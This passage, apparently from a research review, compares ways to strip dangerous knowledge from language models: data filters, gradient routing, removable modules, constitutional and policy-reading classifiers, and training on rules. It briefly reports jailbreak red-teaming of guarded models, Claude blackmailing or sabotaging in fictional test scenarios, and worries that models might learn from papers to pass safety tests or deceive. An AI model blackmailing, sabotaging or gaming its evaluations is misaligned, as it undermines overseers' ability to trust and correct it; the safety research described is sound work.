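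All of these classifiers identify tokens that are about medicine, which may not be exactly the tokens that improve a model's medical ability. Rathi and Radford point out that some text could improve that ability without containing any medical knowledge, and these classifiers would miss it.

### Token and document filters compared

Rathi and Radford compared the two kinds of filter by training models with 521 million parameters and varying how much each filter removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens. Whenever a token filter and a document filter raised loss on medical papers by the same amount, the model trained with the token filter had lower loss on biology papers.

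For any setting of the document filter, some setting of the token filter removes as much medicine and loses less biology. This is a Pareto improvement, so the token filter is the better choice even though developers may disagree about how much biology they would give up to remove more medicine.

The document classifier had the higher F1, at 0.941, but the two scores measure performance on different tasks, and deciding whether a page is mainly medical is easier than classifying each word. Filtering with even a perfect document classifier would either delete the harmless part of a mixed page or leave the medical part in.

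This result is for medicine, and the advantage could be smaller for weapons. Most of the late-stage documents that O'Brien and colleagues removed were scientific papers, and a paper on modifying a virus may discuss that subject throughout, leaving little harmless text for a token filter to keep. However, Rathi and Radford found that token filtering's advantage over document filtering grew with model size.

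### What wrong labels do

A token filter makes many more decisions than a document filter, and some of them will be wrong. To see how much this matters, Rathi and Radford took the labels from their best classifier, which already disagreed with the autoencoder on 11% of tokens, and flipped a random share $r$ of them. This raises the error rate to

$$0.11(1-r) + 0.89r.$$

Flipping one label in twenty, for example, raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. The researchers then trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each error rate. The first few extra errors made the filter much less effective at suppressing medical knowledge, and further errors mattered less once the labels were already bad.

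A model can learn from only a few missed passages, so lowering the classifier's threshold can be worthwhile even though the filter then removes more harmless text. Suppose a corpus has 100 billion tokens, and the filter is meant to remove the 20 billion that are medical. At a high threshold, it catches 90% of the medical tokens and wrongly removes 2% of the rest, leaving 2 billion medical tokens and about 78 billion harmless ones. At a lower threshold, it catches 99% and wrongly removes 30%, leaving 0.2 billion and 56 billion. The model then trains on a tenth as much medical text and still has 70% of the harmless text.

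Rathi and Radford tested this by training models at several thresholds. At any given size, models trained with the lowest thresholds, which remove the most text, were worse at everything, including subjects the filter was meant to spare. But as these models grew, they came closer to the ideal of knowing everything except medicine. Their explanation is that a large model can learn a harmless subject from the remaining text, as long as the filter hasn't removed all of it. A lower threshold therefore suits developers with plenty of compute and text. It is a poor choice for a small model, or when a harmless subject has few documents to begin with.

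Randomly flipped labels are also less harmful than real mistakes, which tend to repeat. A classifier trained mostly on papers may miss the same kind of forum post every time. Rathi and Radford tested this indirectly by training a weak classifier on a very small language model and using its labels, including their systematic mistakes, to train a stronger one. The stronger classifier outperformed the weak one when both worked on tokens, but did worse than the weak one when both worked on documents.

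### Confining knowledge to a removable part of the network

At any threshold, a filter either misses some dangerous text or removes some harmless text. Another group of methods keeps the whole corpus and trains the model so that what it learns from the dangerous text goes mainly into a part of the network that the developer can remove afterwards.

These methods change the gradient, the set of weight changes that training calculates after each prediction. Normally all the weights change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced gradient routing, in which the developer blocks or scales some of the changes depending on what the text is about.

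In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained a small language model on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from those that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, which were one story in five. They added extra neurons to the network, steered what the model learned from these stories into them, and then deleted those neurons. A little more training on other stories repaired some of the damage from the deletion.

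Filtering was the hardest method to reverse by retraining when Cloud and colleagues labelled all the forest stories, but gradient routing removed more than filtering did when they left some unlabelled. The unlabelled stories went through training like any others, so the whole network could learn from them. Cloud and colleagues explain the result by what they call absorption. Once the extra neurons have learned something useful about forests, they also help predict the unlabelled forest stories. The model then makes fewer mistakes on those stories, so the rest of the network learns less about forests from them.

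Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated absorption with a single word. They trained a model so that whatever it learned from predicting "California" went into one number in its internal representation. After training, that number was also linked to Oregon, Texas, Sacramento and other related words, even though the training had singled out only "California".

Cloud and colleagues' test closest to weapons knowledge was less convincing. In a model with 700 million parameters, they confined learning from 20 words related to virology, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to a small set of neurons. Deleting those neurons damaged the model's predictions of ordinary web text even more than its predictions of virology papers. They then repaired the model with a short round of training on web text, and retrained it briefly on two virology documents to test how much of its virology ability it would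 recover. Its loss on virology ended 0.18 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 higher on web text. The gap was nearly as large when they excluded the 20 words from the calculation, so the model had lost more than its ability to predict those words. Still, the 0.18 rise was small compared with the initial rise of 1.69 after the deletion.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that does less damage. In each layer of the network they reserve a few neurons and one attention head, a component that carries information between tokens, for the target domain. Training then treats text in one of three ways:

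- On text that the classifier confidently labels as dangerous, the model uses all its weights to predict, but only the reserved weights change.
- On text that the classifier confidently labels as harmless, the reserved weights are switched off, so the rest of the network learns to manage without them.
- On everything else, including dangerous text that the classifier missed, training proceeds as normal and any weight can change.

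When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Shilov and colleagues tested this on a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target for removal. When they hid a fifth of the Spanish stories among the unlabelled text, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens with no restriction on what it could learn. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, about 0.7% as many. A filter that missed the same stories would have let the model learn from all 144 million.

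This share, which Shilov and colleagues call leakage, stayed at or below 2% even when 40% of the Spanish stories were hidden, and it was lower in larger models. They also found direct evidence of absorption. When they fed the trained model Spanish text without restricting the gradient, the reserved weights changed the most in relative terms, while English text mostly changed the other weights.

The method makes the model somewhat less capable in general. When the classifier missed 1% of the Spanish stories, the model was about as good at English as a model trained on filtered text was after 80% of its training. Shilov and colleagues also simulated many classifiers of different quality. Filtering matched their method at removing Spanish only when the classifier caught every Spanish story. At nearly all other settings, their method removed more Spanish but left the model worse at English.

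They then tried a more realistic case, removing biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, which assigns each article one main subject, so biology also turns up in articles labelled as something else. They compared their method with a narrow filter that removed only biology articles and a broad one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives their results as compute penalties. A penalty of 95% means an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 95% less compute.

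| | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Culture, geography and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Broad filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Reserved weights | 99% | 38% | 5% |

A high penalty is good in the biology column and bad in the others. Some figures are negative because the filtered models were trained on other articles with the compute that would have gone to biology, which made them better at general subjects than an ordinary model.

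The advantage of reserved weights is less clear in the table than in the Spanish test. Reserved weights removed the most biology, but the narrow filter removed almost as much and did far less damage to the model's performance on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that filtering might look practical from these figures, but they expect it to fall behind in much larger models, which can learn more from the few examples a filter misses. Their models were too small for a test like WMDP, so they measured only loss.

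Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, went further and gave each subject its own removable part. Most of their tests used a model with 800 million parameters. It trained on general web text, code and papers, plus a small amount of text on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each layer had a large core and four modules, one per subject and each a tenth of the core's size. If $E_0$ is the core and $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$, the output for an input $h$ is

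$$E_0(h) + \sum_{i=1}^{4} m_i E_i(h),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

When the model trains on virology papers, the core and the virology module are both on. The module learns from every batch, but the core learns from only about half. This lets a little virology into the core but improves performance when the module is on. When the model trains on general text, the core learns from every batch. In one batch out of five, a randomly chosen module is also on, so that the core learns to work with or without it.

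With accurate labels, switching off a module worked about as well as filtering out its subject, and results were similar for models of up to 5 billion parameters. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data, switching off modules removed more knowledge than filtering did. They measured how far through its training an ordinary model would be when it reached the same loss on the removed subjects, so a lower figure means that more knowledge is gone. The figure was 85% for filtering and 60% for the modules. Even a model that had never seen a virology paper would score well above zero, because knowing general English also helps it predict such papers.

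### One model with the knowledge and one without

If the dangerous knowledge is in a removable part of the model, a developer can offer the full version to vetted users, such as vaccine researchers, and the reduced version to everyone else. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an advantage over filtering, which produces a single model without that knowledge.

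The method saves more training runs as the number of versions grows. Roland and colleagues wanted five versions: one with none of the four subjects, and four with one subject each. Filtering needed five training runs to produce them, and their method needed one. Since the four modules can be on or off in any combination, the same run can in principle supply 16 versions. With all four modules on, the model was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, even though it had never trained with all four on.

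Making the full version useful enough to offer conflicts with keeping the knowledge contained. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia model, the few reserved weights learned biology so slowly that the compute penalty on biology was 85% even before deletion, so the model would have been of little use to a biologist. Reserving more weights and letting biology text change some of the shared ones lowered that penalty to 30%, but it also lowered the penalty after deletion from 99% to 88%, which is less than the narrow filter achieved.

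A developer can get two versions more simply by training a model on filtered text and then teaching a copy the missing subject. Rathi and Radford consider this practical because filtering has most of its effect early in training. Roland and colleagues tested a variant in which they trained a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each subject and left the original weights unchanged. With accurate labels, this did as well as their modules. It did worse when they switched on several adapters at once. With half the labels missing, it removed no more than filtering did, because the original model had already learned from the unlabelled text.

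Keeping a full version also creates a risk that filtering avoids, because its weights still contain the dangerous knowledge. A developer that releases open weights has to delete the module first, and one that runs both versions has to protect the full weights from theft. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation between the modules and the core.

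## Teaching what is dangerous by description or by example

A developer can define dangerous text for a classifier or give it labelled examples. Similarly, a developer can teach the language model itself to decline dangerous requests through refusal training, which works by example, or by training it on documents that explain what is dangerous and why. Descriptions would be convenient for a model trained on filtered data, because the developer could name a danger without teaching the model the details that the filter removed.

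Written definitions have worked well for classifiers, though mostly when used to produce examples. The evidence for language models is more mixed, and few published comparisons change only whether the model is taught by description or by example.

### A definition that won the test and failed as a filter

Chen and colleagues compared ways of scoring text for Anthropic's weapons filter. A prompted classifier, which was given a written definition, narrowly beat a fine-tuned one, which had learned from labelled text. But the prompted classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the fine-tuned one was much smaller than even Claude 3.5 Haiku, itself a lighter model than Sonnet. The small gap could be due to model size as easily as to whether the classifier was taught by description or by example.

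The prompted classifier did much worse when it was used to recheck real training data that the fine-tuned classifier had flagged. Models trained on the text that passed this two-stage filter scored slightly higher on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered text, so the filter had removed no measurable dangerous knowledge. Filtering with the fine-tuned classifier alone did lower WMDP scores.

Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that real web documents differ from the synthetic ones in the test. The second is that harm may be too nuanced to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn to recognise it from labelled examples.

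A second stage that only rechecks flagged documents will probably weaken the filter somewhat, because it can return documents to the corpus but can't catch any that the first stage missed. Suppose the first stage catches 95% of dangerous documents and the second confirms about 95% of those. The share of dangerous documents left in the corpus roughly doubles, from 5% to 10%, but the two stages together still remove about 90%. For the effect to vanish, the prompted classifier must have cleared most of the documents that mattered, which would be surprising given its F1 of 0.96.

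This supports the first explanation. The test also favoured the prompted classifier, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the documents it then judged. Noise may explain the slight rise in WMDP scores, since the unfiltered models scored only about nine points above guessing, but it's a less convincing explanation for why the scores didn't drop.

The second explanation has less support. Chen and colleagues report no result for a small prompted model or a large fine-tuned one, so they can't separate the prompt's effect from the model's. Their labelled examples also came from a method that starts with a written definition. The prompted classifier may also have applied its definition correctly. A capable model asked to flag weapons content might well let through a legitimate virology paper, even though WMDP tests the expert knowledge found in such papers.

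Filtering also requires a model that can apply the definition. For *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) wrote instructions for scoring web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and had several small models follow them. Llama 3.1 8B gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". The Llama models often gave a 4 or 5 to pages that human reviewers and a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, scored 0.

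Maini and colleagues combined the two approaches. They prompted a different small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, with the same instructions, and fine-tuned a second classifier on about 10,000 pages that a GPT-4 model had already scored. They then gave each page the higher of the two scores. Together the classifiers made a stronger filter than either one alone, although they also gave more safe pages a score above 0.

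### Turning written rules into examples

Chen and colleagues took the method for their fine-tuned classifier from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Sharma and colleagues built classifiers that guard a chat model by checking what users send and what the model writes. Their method starts from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what content is forbidden and what is permitted. In the rules on chemical weapons, for example, the forbidden categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include explaining high-school chemistry.

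The rules become training data in four steps:

1. A model without refusal training writes questions covering every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model discards any refusals that slipped in.
3. Language models translate and paraphrase the texts, and disguise some of them with known jailbreaks, so that the classifier sees the same content in many forms.
4. The developers fine-tune a classifier on the results, together with a large pool of ordinary harmless requests.

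Sharma and colleagues first tried prompted classifiers and had outside testers attack them. They moved to fine-tuning because it let them fix weaknesses systematically and needed much less computation. The written rules remain useful because a developer who learns of a new threat can add a category and generate new examples. The permitted categories also limit over-refusal.

The classifier that checks the chat model's answers has to work while the answer is still appearing. It therefore estimates, after every token, whether the complete answer will be harmful. If $y$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and $t_{1:k}$ stands for the first $k$ of its $T$ tokens, training minimises

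$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{predict}} + \sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{BCE}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:k})\big).$$

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) penalizes the classifier more as its estimated probability moves away from the correct label. The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the classifier able to predict ordinary text. When the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of the guarded model, with rewards of up to $15,000. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody had found a single method that extracted answers to all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail an unguarded model gives. That version refused far too many harmless requests. In automated tests of a later version, the guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers.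 Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took 23.7% more computation. Because only the classifiers differed between the two conditions, this is good evidence that they work. It doesn't show whether examples teach a classifier better than a definition does, because Sharma and colleagues did not publish a matched comparison with a prompted classifier.

The method also needs a generator with enough knowledge of the forbidden subject to write convincing harmful answers. A developer whose models had all been trained on filtered data would have to use a model from elsewhere.

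*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open-weight classifier for user requests. Its developers use a constitution in much the same way, but pay more attention to harmless requests that look harmful. Each rule also lists legitimate uses to protect, such as journalism, legal discussion and defensive security work. The developers then generate harmless examples that share a subject and vocabulary with harmful ones and differ only in intent. Such examples could help a pretraining filter keep pages that only discuss a danger, though they would help less with dual-use science.

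### Classifiers that read the rules each time

A classifier trained on labelled examples has to infer the rules behind the labels, so changing a rule means making new labels and training again. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an alternative, an open-weight model released in October 2025. The developer gives the model a written policy and a text, and the model reasons about how the policy applies, then classifies the text. A gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, for instance, without collecting any labelled posts.

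In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), its technical report on the model, OpenAI describes a test in which each model applied several policies to a text at once. An answer counted as correct only if it was right under every policy.

| Model | Correct under every policy |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
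| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal OpenAI tool) | 52.2% |

OpenAI made each safeguard model by further training the gpt-oss model of the same size, and both received the same policies, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the effect of the extra training. That training added 11.5 points for the smaller model and 13.8 for the larger one. The safeguard models' advantage over gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general-purpose model, did not extend to ToxicChat, a public set of user requests to a chatbot. On that set, gpt-5-thinking had an F1 of 81.0%, slightly above both safeguard models.

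OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the basis for gpt-oss-safeguard, by rewarding it for reaching the same verdicts as human experts. The model learned from many examples how to apply a written rule, and can now apply rules for which it has no examples.

OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends training one for more complex risks. It recommends having a model read the policy at run time when a threat is new, the rules change often or labelled examples are scarce. Reading the policy this way takes a lot of computation, and in some of OpenAI's recent launches safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of the total. For subjects such as biology, the company first runs small classifiers with high recall and sends only what they flag to Safety Reasoner. O'Brien and colleagues likewise ran their word list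 first and sent only what it flagged to ModernBERT. A developer filtering a training corpus would have even more reason to run a simpler filter first, because a policy-reading classifier has to process the policy and write out its reasoning for every document it checks.

### When the real examples are secret

Nuclear weapons are hard to learn about from examples because much of the relevant material is classified. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, to build a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment, then wrote a list of indicators that separate possible weapons work from discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it with Anthropic,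 whose staff turned it into the classifier.

Anthropic also had to keep its users' conversations private, so it tested the classifier on artificial prompts. It generated hundreds of them from some NNSA examples, ran the classifier on them and sent the results to the agency, which checked the labels. The classifier detected 94.8% of the weapons prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

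These three figures also imply that only about a quarter of the test prompts were harmless. All the errors were missed weapons prompts, so if $q$ is the share of prompts about weapons, then $0.052q = 0.038$ and $q$ is about 73%. If the test had 400 prompts, about 110 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless prompts would still have roughly a one in nine chance of flagging none of them. In real use, almost all conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless, so wrongly flagging 2% of those could produce more false alarms than correct ones.

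The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic applied it to a share of real conversations. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged some people who were only discussing events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic has not published how often the classifier is right on real traffic. The artificial test didn't adequately represent real text, which was also a problem with the weapons filter that Chen and colleagues built.

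### Rewriting harmful pages instead of deleting them

Maini and colleagues used their page scores to decide what a language model should learn from each page. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on web text and made four changes to it:

- For pages with a score of 1 to 3, Llama 3.1 8B wrote new versions that explain the subject and its harms. One page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
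- Pages with a score of 4 or 5 became refusal dialogues. A user makes a harmful request based on the page, and an assistant politely declines and explains why.
- Llama then turned such dialogues into moral lessons, written like educational articles on the web.
- In text marked as unsafe, the researchers inserted a special warning tag at random positions, amounting to 5% of the text's length.

The tag also helps when the finished model generates text. A procedure called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag.

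After pretraining, the models were trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Nearly all of them then refused nearly every harmful request, whatever their pretraining data. Because even harmless training can weaken refusals, Maini and colleagues next trained each model a little further on school mathematics problems and measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
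|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages with a score of 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Full method, including tags | 8.4% |

Maini and colleagues added the parts one after another, so the table can't show what each would do alone. Moral lessons lowered the success rate by 5.1 points, refusal dialogues by 8.5 and rewritten pages by 10.2. Maini and colleagues write that moral lessons brought the largest gain, but their drop was the smallest, both in points and as a share of the rate before each step. Each step also added new text, and no model received the same amount of neutral text for comparison.

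The last step changed more than the pretraining data, because the tagged models also saw tags while learning to follow instructions, and SafeBeam changes how a model chooses its words. To test whether tags could work without changes to pretraining, Maini and colleagues added them only to the instruction data of an ordinary model. About 30% of harmful requests to that model succeeded, compared with about 8% for the model with tags in pretraining. But they describe the ordinary model's pretraining as standard, so it apparently also lacked the rewritten pages, refusals and lessons. The gap therefore can't be credited to the timing of the tags alone.

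Training only on pages with a score of 0 made the model five points worse than training on everything. This is the cleanest comparison in the table, since both models trained on unaltered web text and received the same instruction data. Maini and colleagues explain that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. However, both models had refused almost everything before the mathematics training, so the model trained on safe pages had learned to refuse, but its refusals held up less well afterward.

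None of the data changes up to the moral lessons moved the average score on nine standard tests by more than a point. This is weak evidence that the changes did no damage, because the models scored only 27% to 29% on MMLU, barely better than guessing, and so had little knowledge of its subjects to lose.

The method is better suited to shaping a model's propensities than to removing weapons knowledge. Its designers wanted rewritten pages to keep the facts, which makes sense for a page on the history of lynching. But a rewritten paper on making a virus more transmissible would still teach the science, with warnings added. A developer who wants to remove that knowledge could still use refusal dialogues and moral lessons that leave out the technical details.

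### Training on the rules and the reasons behind them

A refusal dialogue shows a model what to do in one situation. In late 2024 OpenAI began teaching its reasoning models the written rules themselves, using a method introduced in *Deliberative alignment* (2024). Earlier methods had used written rules only to decide which answers to reward, so the rules were never in the model's training data.

The method starts with a model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. OpenAI puts the relevant part of its safety policy into the prompt with a user's request, and has the model reason about the policy before answering. It then deletes the policy from the prompt and trains the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer. Because the reasoning refers to rules that are no longer in the prompt, the model has to learn to recall them. The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the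 model tries out answers and a grader that can read the policy scores each one.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user writes in a simple cipher to ask for payment methods that the police cannot trace. The model decoded the request, recalled the rule against helping people break the law and refused. OpenAI found that o1, the first model trained this way, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless requests. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this method, because the other three models differed from o1 in their data, size and training, and they didn't reason at length before answering. By October 2025, OpenAI's main reasoning models all learned its policies directly.

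Other researchers have since used the method to train weaker models. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a stronger "teacher" model reads the policies and writes out its reasoning, and a weaker model trains on the results. Larger teachers gave safer answers. The study also traces some of the weaker model's remaining unsafe behaviour to its state before this training.

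In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic ran a more controlled test of the effect of including reasons in training examples. They tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people or sabotaging work in fictional scenarios that tempted it to. They first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted temptation, but its rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with an added instruction to think carefully about values such as honesty and human oversight, and removed that instruction before training. The assistant in these examples still made the right choice every time, but now it usually explained why. Training on the new responses reduced misconduct to about 3%.

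The results were similar when Kutasov and colleagues limited every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the difference did not come from the number of examples. This is close to an all-else-equal test of adding reasons, though the added instruction may have changed other things about the responses, such as their tone. The test doesn't show whether a description can replace examples, because every transcript still showed the right behaviour.

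Including reasons also helped the model apply the lesson to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues wrote a set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations produced the same improvement as training on about 85 million tokens of the tempting scenarios. Most of the benefit depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution better. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

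This constitution sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, reported that the company was moving away from a simple list for Claude to follow. Kutasov and colleagues also tried to teach the constitution through documents instead of conversations. They trained models on articles about it and on stories of AI systems behaving well, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Because the stories both describe good behaviour and give examples of it, this result doesn't show how much description or example contributed to the drop. In a better-matched test, they put the same content into either documents or conversations. Documents were better for teaching facts about the constitution, but the two formats were closer on open-ended questions about values.

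### Acting on a description alone

To test whether a description can work by itself, researchers have to leave out every example of the behaviour. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) did this with seven invented chatbots. They trained GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German". No training text showed Pangolin answering anything. They then asked the model, in English, how Pangolin would reply to a question about the weather. To succeed, the model had to reply in German without writing out any reasoning first.

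Berglund and colleagues call this out-of-context reasoning, because the model has to use a fact from its training data that isn't in the prompt. When each description appeared in only one wording, the model failed almost every time, even if the description was repeated often. It succeeded much more often when they paraphrased each description in 300 ways. Varying the wording in just a tenth of the training texts was enough to beat an untrained model, which scored 2%. Adding examples of other chatbots' behaviour improved the results further, though the model could succeed without them, and larger models did better.

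In a harder version, the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine two facts from different documents. It sometimes succeeded. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) used similar descriptions of invented chatbots and checked by hand that none contained an example of the behaviour for the model to imitate.

GPT-3 could already write some German, so the description only had to specify when. Similarly, a model with refusal training can already decline requests and needs to learn which ones to refuse. *Programming by Backprop* (2025) examines whether descriptions can also teach a procedure that a model has never seen performed. Its subtitle equates one instruction with 100 examples.

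Learning from descriptions also creates a risk. Berglund and colleagues worried that a model could read about safety tests in published papers and use what it learned to pass them. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out AI research papers that describe effective ways for AI systems to deceive or sabotage, because a model might learn to behave badly from the descriptions alone.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct comparison of descriptions with examples. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training in which a model reads documents about how it should behave. Baines and colleagues invented a trading world where an AI clerk assigns ships' crews to voyages under a charter with seven rules. They wrote documents about all seven rules but demonstrated only five in the later fine-tuning.

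The models followed those five rules almost perfectly even without the documents. The documents helped somewhat with the other two. GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, followed them 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy given unrelated text. For Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%.

Many of the documents contained worked examples of an AI following the charter. Baines and colleagues replaced the examples of the two undemonstrated rules with the same number of tokens of description. They kept everything else the same, including the fine-tuning. They report that the improvement shrank "by a factor of 0.73" for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma, but it is unclear whether these are the shares lost or kept. They conclude that a model needs to see a rule demonstrated somewhere in its training to follow it reliably.

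Baines and colleagues also tested how well a model retains what it learned from documents when it is then trained on contrary examples. At first, the fine-tuning examples fitted the charter and simple profit-seeking equally well. A GLM model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter followed it in 90% of the cases where the two conflicted. They then replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that clearly favoured profit, and the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. When asked about the charter in conversation, it could still state the rules and endorsed them about as often as before.

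A model taught by description could therefore correctly label a request as dangerous and still comply with it. Testing it with questions about the rules would not reveal the problem.

Baines and colleagues mostly trained one model for each condition, on a task much simpler than recognising a dangerous request. Their results also differ from those of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that the benefits of constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The later training may explain the difference. At Anthropic it rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, while Baines and colleagues chose examples that were ambiguous or conflicted with the documents. Baines and colleagues also note that developers may have better methods than the published ones used in the study.

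## Effects on dangerous knowledge and on general ability

Researchers measure a filter's effect by training two models that differ only in their data and comparing their scores. In the main studies, filtered models did worse than unfiltered ones on the target domain and about as well on most other subjects. How much worse they did depends on the test and the model's size as well as the filter, so the headline results, which range from a 33% reduction to a 7,000-fold slowdown, can't be compared directly.

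### A third, or three points

Chen and colleagues trained pairs of medium-sized models on equal numbers of documents, with and without Anthropic's weapons filter. The unfiltered model answered 33.7% of WMDP questions correctly and the filtered one 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, because they count only the part of the score above the 25% that blind guessing would earn:

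$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 33\%.$$

Dividing by a number as small as 8.7 makes the result imprecise. Chen and colleagues give a margin of 0.4 points on each score, and at the extremes of those margins the reduction would be as low as 25% or as high as 41%.

In absolute terms, the filtered model got about three fewer questions right in every hundred. Suppose that a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. Its accuracy is then $k + (1-k)/4$, which gives

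$$k = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

By this estimate, the unfiltered model had learned about 12% of the answers and the filtered one about 8%. The filter had a real effect, but the experiment can't show how large that effect would be on a model that would otherwise learn most of the answers, because the unfiltered model had learned so few.

Chen and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU as a whole, its chemistry and biology questions, and mathematics, and measured how well they predicted prose and code. None of these scores fell significantly at the threshold they chose. Mathematics scores rose at some thresholds and fell at others, which looks like noise. They chose the threshold after comparing several on these same tests, so new questions might show a slightly worse trade-off.

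### Questions that a model can answer without knowing the subject

The unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues trained scored higher, answering 52.8% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, compared with 39.9% for the strong-filter model and 41.2% for the weak-filter model. The filtered models' scores suggest that they still had a good deal of knowledge about the subject.

However, WMDP's biology questions are easier than they look. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger models the four options without the question, and the models chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If they had guessed randomly and independently, all three would have been right on only about 20.

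A filter can't remove the habit of picking the longest answer, so these 405 questions make it look less effective than it is. But they also test some biology. Accuracy on them fell from 73.3% for the unfiltered model to 49.1% for the strong-filter model, a larger drop than on the other questions. This is probably because some of the 405 have only one option that is a true statement, and a model that knows some virology can recognise it without reading the question.

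O'Brien and colleagues corrected for shortcuts in two ways. They dropped the 405 questions, which left a multiple-choice test of 868. They also made a fill-in version in which the model never sees the options side by side. For each possible answer $a$ to a question $q$, they calculated how probable the model found the answer, averaged over its tokens so that long answers had no disadvantage:

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{|a|}\log p(a \mid q),$$

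where $|a|$ is the answer's length. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. They left out 197 questions that make no sense without the full list, such as those with the option "both A and C", and kept 1,076.

The table gives results for four combinations of their filters. The second row is the strong-filter model and the third is the weak-filter model.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in late stage | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, fill-in | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
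|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

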